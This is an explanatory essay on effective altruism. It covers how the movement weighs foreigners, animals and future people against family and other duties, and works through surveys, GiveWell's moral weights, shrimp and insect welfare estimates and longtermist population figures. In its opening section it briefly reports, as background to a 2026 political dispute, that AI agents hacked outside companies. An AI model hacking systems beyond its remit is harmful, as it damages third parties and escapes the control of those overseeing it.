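# Effective altruism as a moral framework: how it weighs distant and large benefits against duties of family, purity and fairness

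## What is effective altruism, and why is its weighting disputed?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on the answer. They count equal benefits equally, whoever receives them, and many of them include animals and people not yet born. In September 2026 this way of counting became an issue in American party politics. The writer of a memo that circulated in the White House accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, identified the writer as a political adviser to President Trump who does not work for the White House. The quarrel began over artificial intelligence, when several heads of AI companies called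 for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump answered that the fears were a hoax, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Effective altruists were drawn into the quarrel because they had helped to shape and fund research on AI safety.

William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, had already made the adviser's complaint about families in *Misanthropic Altruism*, published in Compact, where he accused effective altruists of treating a parent's preference for their own child as an evolutionary defect. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's rich took up the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth. Some of this is ordinary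 political abuse. But the memo's "over" has a serious complaint behind it. Long before anyone in Washington had heard of the movement, moral philosophers were arguing that counting everybody equally leaves out something people owe to those close to them.

### Origin and definition

The movement's founding text is a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, known for its example of a drowning child, in which he argued that distance makes no moral difference to whom one should help. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), seventeen people chose the movement's name by a democratic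 process on 3 December 2011, while they were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. Thibeau estimates in Compact that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025.

For several years effective altruism had no official definition. Most people now start from the one in MacAskill (2017), where *Effective Altruism* defines it as a project of working out, from evidence and argument, "how to benefit others as much as possible", and of acting on the result. MacAskill compares the project with science, which is something people do rather than a list of things they believe. One can look for the most effective charity without any opinion on how much one must give, just as a chemist can be good at chemistry without any opinion on how much time people ought to spend on it. The project does have aims, though, which MacAskill describes as welfarist, impartial and maximising.

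A welfarist judges how good an outcome is by how well the lives in it go. ozymandias (2025), in *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, a post on the movement's own forum, uses the *Mona Lisa* as an example. Many people think it good that the painting exists, whether or not anyone benefits from it. A welfarist values it for the people who enjoy it, and would see no loss if it burned in a sealed vault that nobody would ever open. Welfare can include more than pleasure, such as freedom, virtue or the chance to develop one's gifts. MacAskill treats welfarism as a working assumption, and would rewrite his definition of effective altruism if effective altruists became convinced that the best way to do good involved art or biodiversity for its own sake.

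*Effective Altruism*, an encyclopedia entry by Pummer and MacAskill (2019), illustrates impartiality by comparing two outcomes. In the first, Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100. In the second, Chloe has 1, Anya has 10 and Basilio has 100. From an impartial point of view the two outcomes are equally good, whatever else is true of the three people. The units are only for illustration, and the example does not imply that a unit matters equally at every level of wellbeing. A prioritarian, who thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would rather give an extra unit to whoever has 1 than to whoever has 10. That preference is still impartial because it would hold for anybody in that position.

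Impartiality of this kind gives foreigners and citizens equal weight. Berkey explains in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* that the money goes abroad because a donor can meet a need of the same importance more cheaply in the poorest parts of the world than in a rich country. Equal weight therefore leads to very unequal giving. The adviser's charge still has some force, since anyone who believes that compatriots have a stronger claim will see equal weight as a demotion, and MacAskill's 2019 chapter openly excludes the view that the wellbeing of one's co-nationals counts for more. Including shrimp and future people in the calculation requires further premises about how to weigh the wellbeing of different creatures and about the value of lives that have not begun, and the same chapter leaves room for rival views on both.

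The third aim is maximising, or choosing the option that does the most good. Suppose a fixed budget could restore the sight of either two people or twenty others. Nearly everyone agrees that, other things being equal, helping the twenty does more good, so a maximiser would help them. This comparison already relies on aggregation, which means adding up benefits across people, and other comparisons are harder. Pummer and MacAskill ask whether restoring the sight of a hundred people does more good than saving two from malaria, and they think the answer is not obvious even to someone who has all the facts. One can do more good by giving more or by getting more out of what one gives, and MacAskill's definition concerns only the second. A woman who gives $100 a year to the charity where it helps most has done what the definition describes, and it does not require her to give $200.

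### Consequentialism under another name?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is, and utilitarianism is the version that judges outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing. Together, the three aims look like utilitarianism applied to charity, which is how critics such as John Gray and Giles Fraser have described the movement. Pummer and MacAskill call this a category mistake, because utilitarianism is a moral theory about which acts are right, while effective altruism is a project that people are free to take up or not. MacAskill adds that an effective altruist, unlike a utilitarian, doesn't have to give up his own interests whenever others would gain more, accept any means that produce the best outcome, or equate the good with total wellbeing.

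The reply is correct but limited, because effective altruism still needs to rank outcomes from better to worse, and a utilitarian would mostly recognise its ranking. Effective altruism leaves out the step from "this is best" to "you must do this, by whatever means". The two sides disagree about whether the movement really does without that step.

Pummer and MacAskill address the question of means by changing the definition of effective altruism. One objection is that always promoting the most good would sometimes break our duties not to harm, steal or lie, and our duties to put friends and family ahead of strangers. They first reply that this counts only against always promoting the most good, which nobody has to do. But they admit that this reply is not wholly satisfactory, since a perfect effective altruist who never took a day off would still break these duties. They therefore add that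 an effective altruist looks for whatever does the most good and pursues it "without violating constraints".

The clause answers the memo's charge. Someone who believes that her children come first can look after them, then use the movement's research to decide where the rest of her money goes. But the clause does not specify the constraints, so it tells us little about the people who endorse the definition. Someone who recognises many constraints and someone who recognises none can both accept the definition, yet they would act quite differently towards a family or with a stolen fortune.

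Berkey, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, takes up the question of obligation. He asks how much moral disagreement the movement can accommodate before it stops being distinct. He identifies three core commitments: people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act, everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, and we should base our decisions on evidence. These commitments are compatible with many other moral views. Someone can believe that a stranger's interests matter as much as a neighbour's and still think it wrong to rob the neighbour to help the stranger. They can also favour the worst off, or accept special duties to their children, provided those duties leave room for helping others. Berkey and MacAskill agree on all of this.

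Berkey disagrees that the movement can do without any claim about what people ought to do. Effective altruists criticise donors to opera houses and rich universities, and well-off people who give nothing. If the project were optional, there would be no ground for this criticism. Pummer had earlier proposed a middle way: nobody has to give, but if you do give, it is wrong to choose a much worse option when the better one requires no greater sacrifice from you. Berkey replies that if I may spend my spare income on improving my golf, then giving up something I care about counts as a sacrifice, and so does giving up a donation to a local opera I care about. Pummer's principle therefore lets me fund the opera. It applies only to donors who had no attachment to the charity they picked, such as someone who responded to a well-made television advertisement, so it covers very little of the giving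 that the movement wants to change.

Berkey concludes that effective altruists must accept some unconditional duty to help, though its size is open to argument. A multi-millionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income, all of it to excellent charities, does not in his view qualify, whereas nothing in MacAskill's wording shuts her out. On this point Berkey seems to have the better description of the movement, and MacAskill the better account of what he was doing. MacAskill says openly that he was engineering a concept, one broad enough for people of many moral views to use, and he mentions that Giving What We Can found it more effective to present its pledge as an opportunity than as an obligation. That is a reason for choosing a definition. It is not much evidence about what members believe, and in the movement's 2017 survey, where respondents had to choose, 56.5 per cent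 said "moral duty" or "obligation" and 37.7 per cent "opportunity". (Two years earlier the form had offered "both", and 42 per cent took it.)

Some people inside the movement are blunter than either philosopher. The forum post by ozymandias opens by calling effective altruism a form of maximising, welfarist consequentialism, but it uses "consequentialism" loosely, for a spectrum of views whose extreme almost nobody holds. According to the post, most effective altruists think it wrong to murder an innocent person even for a good result, but the issue rarely comes up because GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, never has to assess a charity that assassinates people. The post is therefore closer to the encyclopedia entry than it sounds, since both allow limits, though they differ on how often those limits matter. Critics do not take it on trust that they rarely matter, because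 of the fraud at FTX, the company of the movement's one-time standard bearer Sam Bankman-Fried.

### What members say they believe

In the 2017 survey of effective altruists, which had 1,843 respondents, 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent towards another kind of consequentialism. Another 5.2 per cent leaned towards virtue ethics and 3.9 per cent towards deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The remaining quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. MacAskill, who reports the figures, warns that anyone could answer the survey, and that one respondent took "utilitarianism" to mean any theory that a utility function can represent. Even allowing generously for these problems, effective altruism has attracted mostly consequentialists, although it is open in principle to people of every moral view.

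In an informal poll of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, *What do staff at CEA believe*, about a third of respondents called themselves "very consequentialist". Many others leaned consequentialist when choosing what their projects should work on but took "a more mundane approach to daily life".

More recent survey answers show how divided members are over the things that the adviser mocked. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, draws on about 1,850 responses. Asked to divide the movement's resources, members gave on average about 37 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, 35 per cent to long-term causes and 24 per cent to animals. The long-term share is not all for hypothetical people, because it also covers global catastrophes, which some members expect within their own lifetimes. When members rated the statement that effects on the very long-term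 future are the most important consideration in doing good, the average was neutral only because the answers clustered at both ends of the scale. Highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to long-term causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human causes, while less engaged members gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. A critic who looks at the movement's most active people will therefore find more of what the memo describes than one who looks at all respondents.

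### The moralities on the other side

An outcome can be the best one available without anybody having a duty to bring it about. According to the forum post, effective altruists generally think it good to visit your own mother in the nursing home, and bad to give her visits to the loneliest resident instead. Yet the loneliest resident might well gain more from the visit. Anyone who accepts both points is distinguishing what would be best from what one ought to do, and most of the opposition to effective altruism concerns that distinction. Some moralities include a personal prerogative, which allows people to favour their own lives and projects to some degree, even at a cost to the greater good. Others include duties that conflict with bringing about the best outcome, or deny that the outcomes were ranked correctly.

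A side constraint is a limit on how one may treat people that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong. They can agree that one death is a better outcome than five and still think that this doesn't settle what to do.

Special obligations are duties owed to particular people because of a relationship or a promise, as a parent owes care to a child. The memo's phrase about families rests on these duties, which have both religious and secular versions. WORLD's *Spreadsheet morality*, written from a Christian standpoint, opposes the movement's calculations with duties to family, church, neighbour and stranger, in that order. Someone who believes in special obligations may give generously to strangers, but she objects to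 reasoning that starts by treating her daughter as one candidate for help among eight billion.

Fairness concerns how a good is shared as well as how much of it there is. Suppose two groups are equally badly off, but a dollar does very slightly more for the first. A utilitarian with a fixed fund should give it all to the first group. Many people feel that this wrongs the second group, even though it maximizes total wellbeing. Berkey points out that effective altruists can share this feeling, since the movement's core commitments do not rule out giving weight to distribution. MacAskill, however, thinks it unlikely that members would work on correcting an injustice if they believed something else would do more good.

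Effective altruism is furthest from duties of purity, which rest on the concern that some acts degrade or defile a person, a body or something sacred, whether or not anyone is harmed. The forum post uses the kosher rules as its example of a morality that does not look to consequences. An observant Jew does not weigh the covenant against the taste of a bacon cheeseburger. A welfarist can count the meaning that keeping kosher gives to a believer's life, but has nothing to say about the rules themselves.

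Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, covers most of these concerns. It sorts people's moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, though the number of categories varies by author. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025), a study of language models, uses six, adding liberty and calling purity "sanctity". The theory describes what people respond to when they judge right and wrong, but the fact that many people recoil from something is not in itself a reason to think it wrong. Its categories also only partly match those of philosophers. Fairness and purity appear by name and special obligations fall mostly under loyalty, but side constraints have no category, because a ban on pushing the bystander is more a limit on what one may do out of care than a separate concern.

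According to ozymandias, effective altruists weigh care far above the other moral foundations, and often regard purity, authority and even loyalty as biases. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*. They gave moral questionnaires to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 demographically similar adults from the general population. Effective altruists scored below the general sample on loyalty, authority, purity and fairness, but did not differ on care. These results support the forum post's claim about relative weights, but not its suggestion that effective altruists have an unusually strong care impulse. Law and colleagues suggest that almost everybody may endorse care, in which case the scale would hardly distinguish exceptionally caring people from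 average ones.

The low score on fairness also calls for caution, because the questionnaires combine two ideas of fairness, equal shares and reward in proportion to contribution. People who want to help strangers regardless of merit could easily reject proportional reward but still believe in equal shares, and their score would still drop.

Two further measures separate impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone, from instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people to benefit a larger number. Effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. They also scored 0.96 standard deviations above the general sample on instrumental harm. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more accepting of such harm than about five in six ordinary adults. The organ donors, who had donated to strangers, showed no such tendency, and effective altruists scored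 1.18 standard deviations above them. These scores record agreement with statements on a form, not harmful behavior, but the result fits poorly with a definition of effective altruism that includes the phrase "without violating constraints".

Law and colleagues also asked how much moral concern people felt for different beings. Effective altruists reported less concern for friends and family than either of the other groups, and more concern than the general sample for every other category of people, including villains, and for animals. This gives limited support to the adviser's phrase about families, because caring less about family than other people do is far from putting shrimp ahead of one's family.

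## How does it compare a distant stranger, or an animal, with someone close?

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the movement's founding essay, in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. He noted that Australia, one of the more generous countries for its size, had sent them less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house. He thought governments and private citizens were both behaving indefensibly, and tried to show this from premises most of them already held.

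### Singer's argument

The argument's first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. Its second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, and much of what they would otherwise buy, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed, has no comparable importance. The conclusion is that they ought to give that money away, and that they do wrong if they keep it.

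Singer doesn't defend the opening premise, and tells anyone who disagrees to stop reading. His argument rests mainly on the second premise, which he gives in a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, just quoted, I may stop giving only when the next gift would cause something about as bad as what it prevents. If few other people give, I might have to keep giving until another pound would cause me and my dependents as much suffering as it would relieve in Bengal. The weak version requires me to prevent something *very* bad when I can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. I ought to wade in and save the child, because muddying my clothes is insignificant beside the child's death.

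Singer's definition of "comparable moral importance" is broader than people tend to remember. It covers causing something comparably bad, failing to promote a comparable good, and "doing something that is wrong in itself". So the principle doesn't require anyone to rob a neighbour for famine relief. A mother who believes that neglecting her own child is wrong in itself can also accept it, and Singer would then have to argue with her about what counts as neglect.

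According to Singer, it makes no moral difference whether the person we can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name we will never know. Being close to someone may make us more likely to help them, but it doesn't show that we ought to help them first. He accepts one reason for starting near home, that we may know better what a neighbour needs and be better able to provide it. He thought this may once have justified caring more about the poor of one's own town than about famine in India, but that by 1971 fast transport and relief workers on the spot had nearly removed this advantage.

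Singer treats the number of other possible helpers in the same way. He argues that even if £5 from everyone would be enough, a person may owe more than £5, because not everyone gives that much.

Singer's case against giving weight to distance is conditional, though. He writes that *if* we accept any principle of impartiality, we cannot discriminate against people for being far away. Someone who puts kin or compatriots first has not accepted the principle in the form he needs, and agreeing that she should save a child drowning in a pond doesn't commit her to it. As *Of drowning children near and far* (2015) points out, the Confucian philosopher Mencius also used the example of a child in danger, more than two thousand years earlier, to show that everybody naturally feels alarm and compassion for the child. Confucians built a morality of graded concern on that feeling, strongest towards parents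 and weaker as it spreads outward.

### Can nearness matter?

The pond differs from Bengal in much more than distance. The child is in front of me, I may be the only person there, the rescue will almost certainly work, and it happens once. A *Study Guide* to the essay groups the usual objections under salience, repeatability and emergencies. Repeatability is perhaps the most troublesome. Ruining one pair of shoes to save one child wouldn't change my life much, but there is always another child whom a donation could save.

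The philosopher Frances Kamm made a tidier objection, most fully in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). She argued that to find out whether distance matters, we have to compare two cases that differ only in distance. Suppose I am abroad and pass a pond where a child is drowning. I alone can help, by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In the second case, the machine is still beside me and still certain to work, but the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm judged that I have a stronger duty in the near case. She suggested that morality permits each of us to give extra weight to our own concerns from our own standpoint, and that this permission brings with it responsibility for what is around us. She still thought we have duties to distant people, and that a much greater need far away could come first.

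The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann ran five experiments, published in 2013, that tested whether other people share Kamm's judgment. They separated distance from the things that usually go with it, such as how directly one learns of the need, whether the victim belongs to one's own group and how effective one's help will be. Distance alone then made no difference to how strong an obligation people felt. Kamm could reply that careful reflection picks up something that survey participants miss, so the result doesn't refute her. But her argument rests on a judgment about cases, and it is a problem for her if most people don't make that judgment when the cases are well matched.

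Kamm's point would also give little support to the adviser who complained of "foreigners over citizens". El Paso is a short walk from Ciudad Juárez and some two thousand miles from Boston. Anyone in El Paso who puts Bostonians ahead of people in Ciudad Juárez is relying on shared citizenship, which is a kind of special obligation and needs its own defence. Most domestic charity goes to people the donor will never meet and may not live near.

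### The weighting as a sum

Here is the effective altruist's comparison with its parts showing:

value = Σ wᵢ × Δuᵢ

The sum Σ wᵢΔuᵢ multiplies the change in each affected individual's wellbeing (Δuᵢ) by a weight (wᵢ) and adds up the results. Impartiality sets every weight to 1. Under a partial morality, a mother might give her daughter a weight of 20, her neighbours 3, a foreigner 1 and a shrimp 0. Few people who think this way would put figures on it, and some duties don't behave like weights at all. A father who has promised to fetch his daughter from school doesn't decide whether to go by calculating how much weight her wellbeing should get. Still, the notation makes it possible to ask how partial someone would have to be before the sum favoured spending money on those close to them rather than on distant strangers or animals.

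The answer depends on how much each person's wellbeing would change (Δu). Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount for anyone. If someone living on $500 a year receives $1,000, her income triples and her wellbeing rises by ln 3, or about 1.10. If someone living on $50,000 receives it, his income rises by 2 per cent and his wellbeing by ln 1.02, or about 0.02. The poorer person gains about 55 times as much, so if both people's wellbeing is weighted equally, the money goes to the poorer person abroad.

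Even a donor who cares ten times as much about a compatriot on $50,000 as about a stranger overseas should send the $1,000 overseas, and would have to care more than 55 times as much to keep it at home. The threshold falls if the compatriot is poor. For an American living on $15,000, the gain is ln(16/15), about 0.065, and a weight above 17 is enough. So somebody who weights compatriots at 20 can consistently give to poor Americans but not to comfortable ones. An impartial donor and a moderately patriotic one therefore disagree less in practice than it sounds, and their disagreement is over whether to help poor people at home or abroad.

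These ratios depend on the curve relating income to wellbeing. If a dollar did everybody equal good, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no reason to send money to the poor in particular. On a curve steeper than the logarithm that some economists use, where wellbeing falls with the inverse of income, the same two people differ by a factor of 3,400. Hardly anyone rejects the general idea that a dollar does more good for a poorer person, because it is also the standard argument for progressive taxes. The economist Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, applies it to Elon Musk, who wouldn't notice losing $1 billion, while the same money would give 10,000 working-class people $100,000 each. Smith finds this case clear enough, then asks how far one can push the principle.

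### What GiveWell pays to save a life

GiveWell compares giving people cash with preventing a child's death from malaria by assigning every kind of outcome a number, which it calls a moral weight. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 to averting the death of a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over eighty. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability counts as 2.3, scaled down for milder conditions. Clubfoot in both feet has a severity of 0.237, so correcting it for fifty years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27.

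The w's depend on who receives the benefit, while GiveWell's weights mostly estimate how large it is. A death at five counts for more than a death at eighty largely because the child loses more life. Years lost don't fully explain the weights, though, since a newborn loses more years than a five-year-old but has a lower weight. GiveWell's staff had considered, among other things, how personhood develops and how much grief a death causes at different ages, so a critic could fairly say that the weights include a little of w.

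GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) lists very rough estimates of what $10,000 might achieve. Multiplying them by the weights gives the following totals.

| What $10,000 might do | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Double consumption for 15 very poor people for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Correct clubfoot for 8 children | 30 | 240 |
| Prevent 2 children from dying of malaria | 127 | 254 |

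Malaria prevention comes out about 17 times as good as cash. It would still win if a child's life were worth only eight doublings of consumption. Clubfoot treatment is so close behind that a modest change in the weight for disability would put it ahead. These totals leave out side benefits, such as what cash does for the recipients' neighbours or how much illness the malaria programme prevents, and GiveWell includes many more factors when it actually decides on a grant. (Harms that aid may do are another matter, which belongs with the question of harmful means.)

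Averting two deaths for $10,000 costs $5,000 a life. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) cites GiveWell's count of $1.4 billion directed to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives. That is an average of about $4,100 a life over years of grants.

The cost of saving a life matters to Singer's pond analogy. In the October essay, the rescuer only ruins a pair of shoes, which cost far less than the $5,000 it takes to save a life by donating. Many people would call $5,000 a morally significant sacrifice, and the weak version of his principle would then let them keep the money. The strong version would not, since losing $5,000 is hardly comparable to a child's death for anyone who can spare it. An effective altruist may answer that nobody has to pay the full $5,000, because a $50 donation is insignificant to the donor and saves, in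 expectation, a hundredth of a life. But the next $50 is just as insignificant, so this answer faces the problem of repeatability again.

Until 2019, GiveWell set its numbers by combining values that each staff member proposed, rather than deriving them from a theory. Early that year, averting a child's death counted as 48 and averting an adult's as 85. GiveWell worried that its staff knew little about the lives of the people they were weighing, so it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents put more value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than the staff had, and more than researchers would have predicted from surveys in rich countries, according to IDinsight's *Save a life or give cash*. They also valued children under five above everyone older, the reverse of the staff's order.

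When researchers asked recipients to weigh saving lives against giving cash, the answers were hard to turn into numbers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of respondents always chose saving another life, however many people could be helped with cash instead. Some said that life has inherent value and that no sum could justify giving up the chance to save one, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*. Taken literally, such answers give saving a life infinite weight, but people may also answer this way because the choice is hypothetical and a stranger is asking. GiveWell (2019) warned against relying too heavily on the results and settled on a weight of 100 for both a child and an adult.

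The finer differences by age come from a 2020 survey of about 70 of GiveWell's largest donors. GiveWell admits that they were not a diverse group and knew little about the lives they were asked to value. The age weights therefore largely reflect the views of rich donors, although the ratio of lives to income draws partly on those of poor Ghanaians and Kenyans. The new age weights made little difference to the rankings. GiveWell calculated in 2020 that they raised three life-saving charities by 4 to 13 per cent relative to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash.

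Even with the staff's old figure of 48 for a child, the malaria money in the table does about six times as much good as the cash. The choice of weights matters more for programmes near GiveWell's threshold for funding. GiveWell funds few programmes that aim mainly at raising incomes, and if it doubled the value of consumption, some that now fall short might qualify. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and ad hoc, and in 2025 it paid IDinsight to review the newer research and try better ways of asking the question.

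### Counting shrimp

Nothing in the sum requires *i* to be human. An impartial welfarist has to count an animal's pain if the animal feels any, and the difficulty is in estimating Δu for a creature that cannot answer a survey. Researchers split the estimate into factors:

value = number of animals × probability of sentience × welfare range × intensity × duration

Sentience is the capacity to feel anything. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, as a fraction of the same distance in a human. Intensity is how much of that range a particular harm uses up.

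The welfare ranges that effective altruists use most come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. In 2023 its team, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, published a median estimate for shrimp of 0.031, about 3 per cent of a human's range. The figure already allows for the possibility that shrimp feel nothing, so it covers two of the factors. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 shrimp suffocate for twenty minutes each, at half the worst intensity they can feel. Then 1,000 × 0.031 × 0.5 × ⅓ of an hour comes to about 5.2 hours of the worst suffering a human can undergo.

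This need not trouble a parent much. If she gives her child a weight of 100, those thousand shrimp count for as much as three minutes of the same suffering in the child. But fish farms around the world kill hundreds of billions of shrimp, and on these assumptions each hundred billion adds up to about 59,000 years of suffering, without the child's extra weight. People who give money to have shrimp stunned before slaughter do so because there are so many shrimp and helping each one costs so little, not because they think a shrimp matters more than a daughter.

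The 0.031 is much less certain than it looks. Rethink Priorities' range for shrimp runs from zero to slightly more than a human's. This figure is a median, but an expected value needs the mean, which is higher when a distribution has a long upper tail. The estimate also assumes hedonism, on which welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. If friendships and achievements are part of what makes a human life good, the figure for shrimp should be lower. And the team could infer the intensity of feeling only from behaviour and features of the nervous system.

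### Do insects matter more than people?

In September 2026 Matthew Adelstein, a young philosophy student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, published a calculation of this kind in a post titled "Insects Matter More Than People". He meant all insects together compared with all people together. The post appeared just as the dispute over the White House memo was bringing the movement new and hostile readers, and according to Smith it drew a huge amount of scorn. On 20 September Adelstein added a note saying that he spoke only for himself and that his was a minority view among both utilitarians and effective altruists.

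*When the numbers don't add up* (Koenfucius, 2026) gives the inputs to Adelstein's estimate of insect suffering. Insects outnumber people by about 100 million to one, and some 600 billion of them die every second. Adelstein assumes their pain is a ten-thousandth as intense as ours, which he calls conservative, and concludes that insects probably suffer more in a day than humanity has in its whole history.

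That conclusion depends on counting deaths. At 600 billion a second, about 52 quadrillion insects die in a day. Divided by 10,000, that is equivalent to about 5 trillion human deaths, more than forty times the number of people who have ever been born. If one counts living insects instead, there are 10,000 humans' worth of insects for each person alive, so a day of their suffering equals about 27 years of present-day humanity's. That falls well short of all human history, unless insects spend far more of their time in pain than we do. Comparing deaths also leaves out the many other ways people suffer.

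Critics mostly disputed the claim that insects feel pain. Beijer (2026), in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, quotes Adelstein putting the odds at "over 50%" and replies that pain in mammals has a lot to do with the cerebral cortex, which insects lack, and that reacting to an injury is different from feeling it. He is right that the post answers a very large question very quickly. But even if Adelstein lowered the probability to 1%, with insect pain at a ten-thousandth of human pain, there would still be 100 human equivalents of insects for every person. For that number to fall to one, the probability would have to be one in 10,000, and Beijer writes only that insects "probably" don't experience pain as humans do.

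The number of insects drives the result. With 100 million insects to each person, insects outweigh people unless the product of all the other factors is below one in 100 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a ten-thousandth from a billionth here. People who want a small number for an insect's pain tend to choose one that feels small, such as a ten-thousandth. A commenter in *Thinking insect suffering is the biggest deal in the world* argues that if ordinary people name a figure that makes insects matter most, when they plainly believe the opposite, we should presume that the figure is too high. Another replies that most people have never thought about insects, so their guess at a number may rest on more reflection than the belief it contradicts. I'm not sure either argument is stronger, since both rely on the opinions of people who, by their own account, have hardly considered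 the question.

The total would be zero if insects were certainly not sentient. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, a debate in which Adelstein took part, another speaker suggests that a creature may have to reach some threshold before it is sentient at all. But the speaker says only that this is possible, so an expected-value calculation multiplies by the probability that insects are sentient. Doubt about sentience therefore reduces the total but still leaves it large. Adelstein accepts this consequence, and argues in *Insects are not moderately important* that one can hold that insects don't matter, or that they matter infinitely less than people, but not that they matter somewhat.

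Fischer reports in *Caring about bugs isn't weird* that entomologists generally accept "some concern" for the animals they study. They still kill insects to document them and still manage insect populations, but most would rather kill fewer and use methods that aren't aversive. This rule covers how to treat the insects in front of you and doesn't involve adding up their pain. One can keep it by rejecting the two assumptions Koenfucius identifies in the post: that pain adds up across individuals, and that insect pain is some fraction of human pain. But refusing to add has a drawback, because adding is also the reason to favour curing twenty blind people over two.

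Those who do keep adding must ask whether an insect's life is good or bad for the insect. Adelstein estimates that every dollar given to charities that save human lives prevents around 14,000 years of insect life, because people displace insects. At $5,000 a life, saving one child prevents 70 million insect-years. If an insect counts for a ten-thousandth of a human, that is 7,000 human-equivalent years, against the sixty or so that the child may live. Adelstein is pretty sure that insect lives are mostly bad if insects are conscious, since most die soon after hatching. In that case, saving the child is far better than GiveWell thinks. If insect lives are mostly good, saving the child does far more harm than good. On these inputs, a malaria charity's effect on insects outweighs its effect on people, so whether to support it depends on whether insect lives are good or bad, which nobody knows.

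Effective altruists generally do not reason this way. They appear to divide money between causes and add up benefits within each one. GiveWell's weights cover consumption, death and ill health in humans, but not animals. Members would on average give animals about a quarter of the movement's resources, and no single calculation with Adelstein's inputs would produce that share.

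## How can people who do not yet exist outweigh the living?

Insects outweighed people in Adelstein's calculation because there are so many of them, and future people outweigh the living for the same reason. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions made today. Its standard defence is *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), and an updated version appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

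In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything more than about a century away. Their argument covers a society or donor choosing among all possible causes, and a graduate choosing a career. They argue that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. They treat what is best and what anyone ought to do as separate questions, and start with what is best.

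One present-day benchmark for spending on the far future is insecticide-treated bednets. GiveWell estimated in 2020 that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. By this comparison, a project aimed at the far future does more good if each $100 spent on it adds more than 0.025 lives in expectation. The comparison leaves out animals and any effect that a saved child's descendants may have on later centuries.

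### How many people are still to come?

Our species has lasted more than 200,000 years, which suggests that it would survive at least another 87,000 if natural disasters were the only threat. A typical mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. A million more years at 10 billion lives a century would mean a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) people. If people settle space, or if computers can run conscious minds, the total would be much larger. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates the totals for such futures.

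| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability, and the largest possible future nearly always dominates that sum. A 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people contributes 10³² lives, while near-certainty that we stay on Earth contributes 10¹⁴. For the two to count equally, the chance of settling the galaxy would have to be about one in 10²². A 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out soon only halves the total. People who find galactic settlement far-fetched tend to give it a probability that feels small, but even at 0.01 per cent it still dominates the sum.

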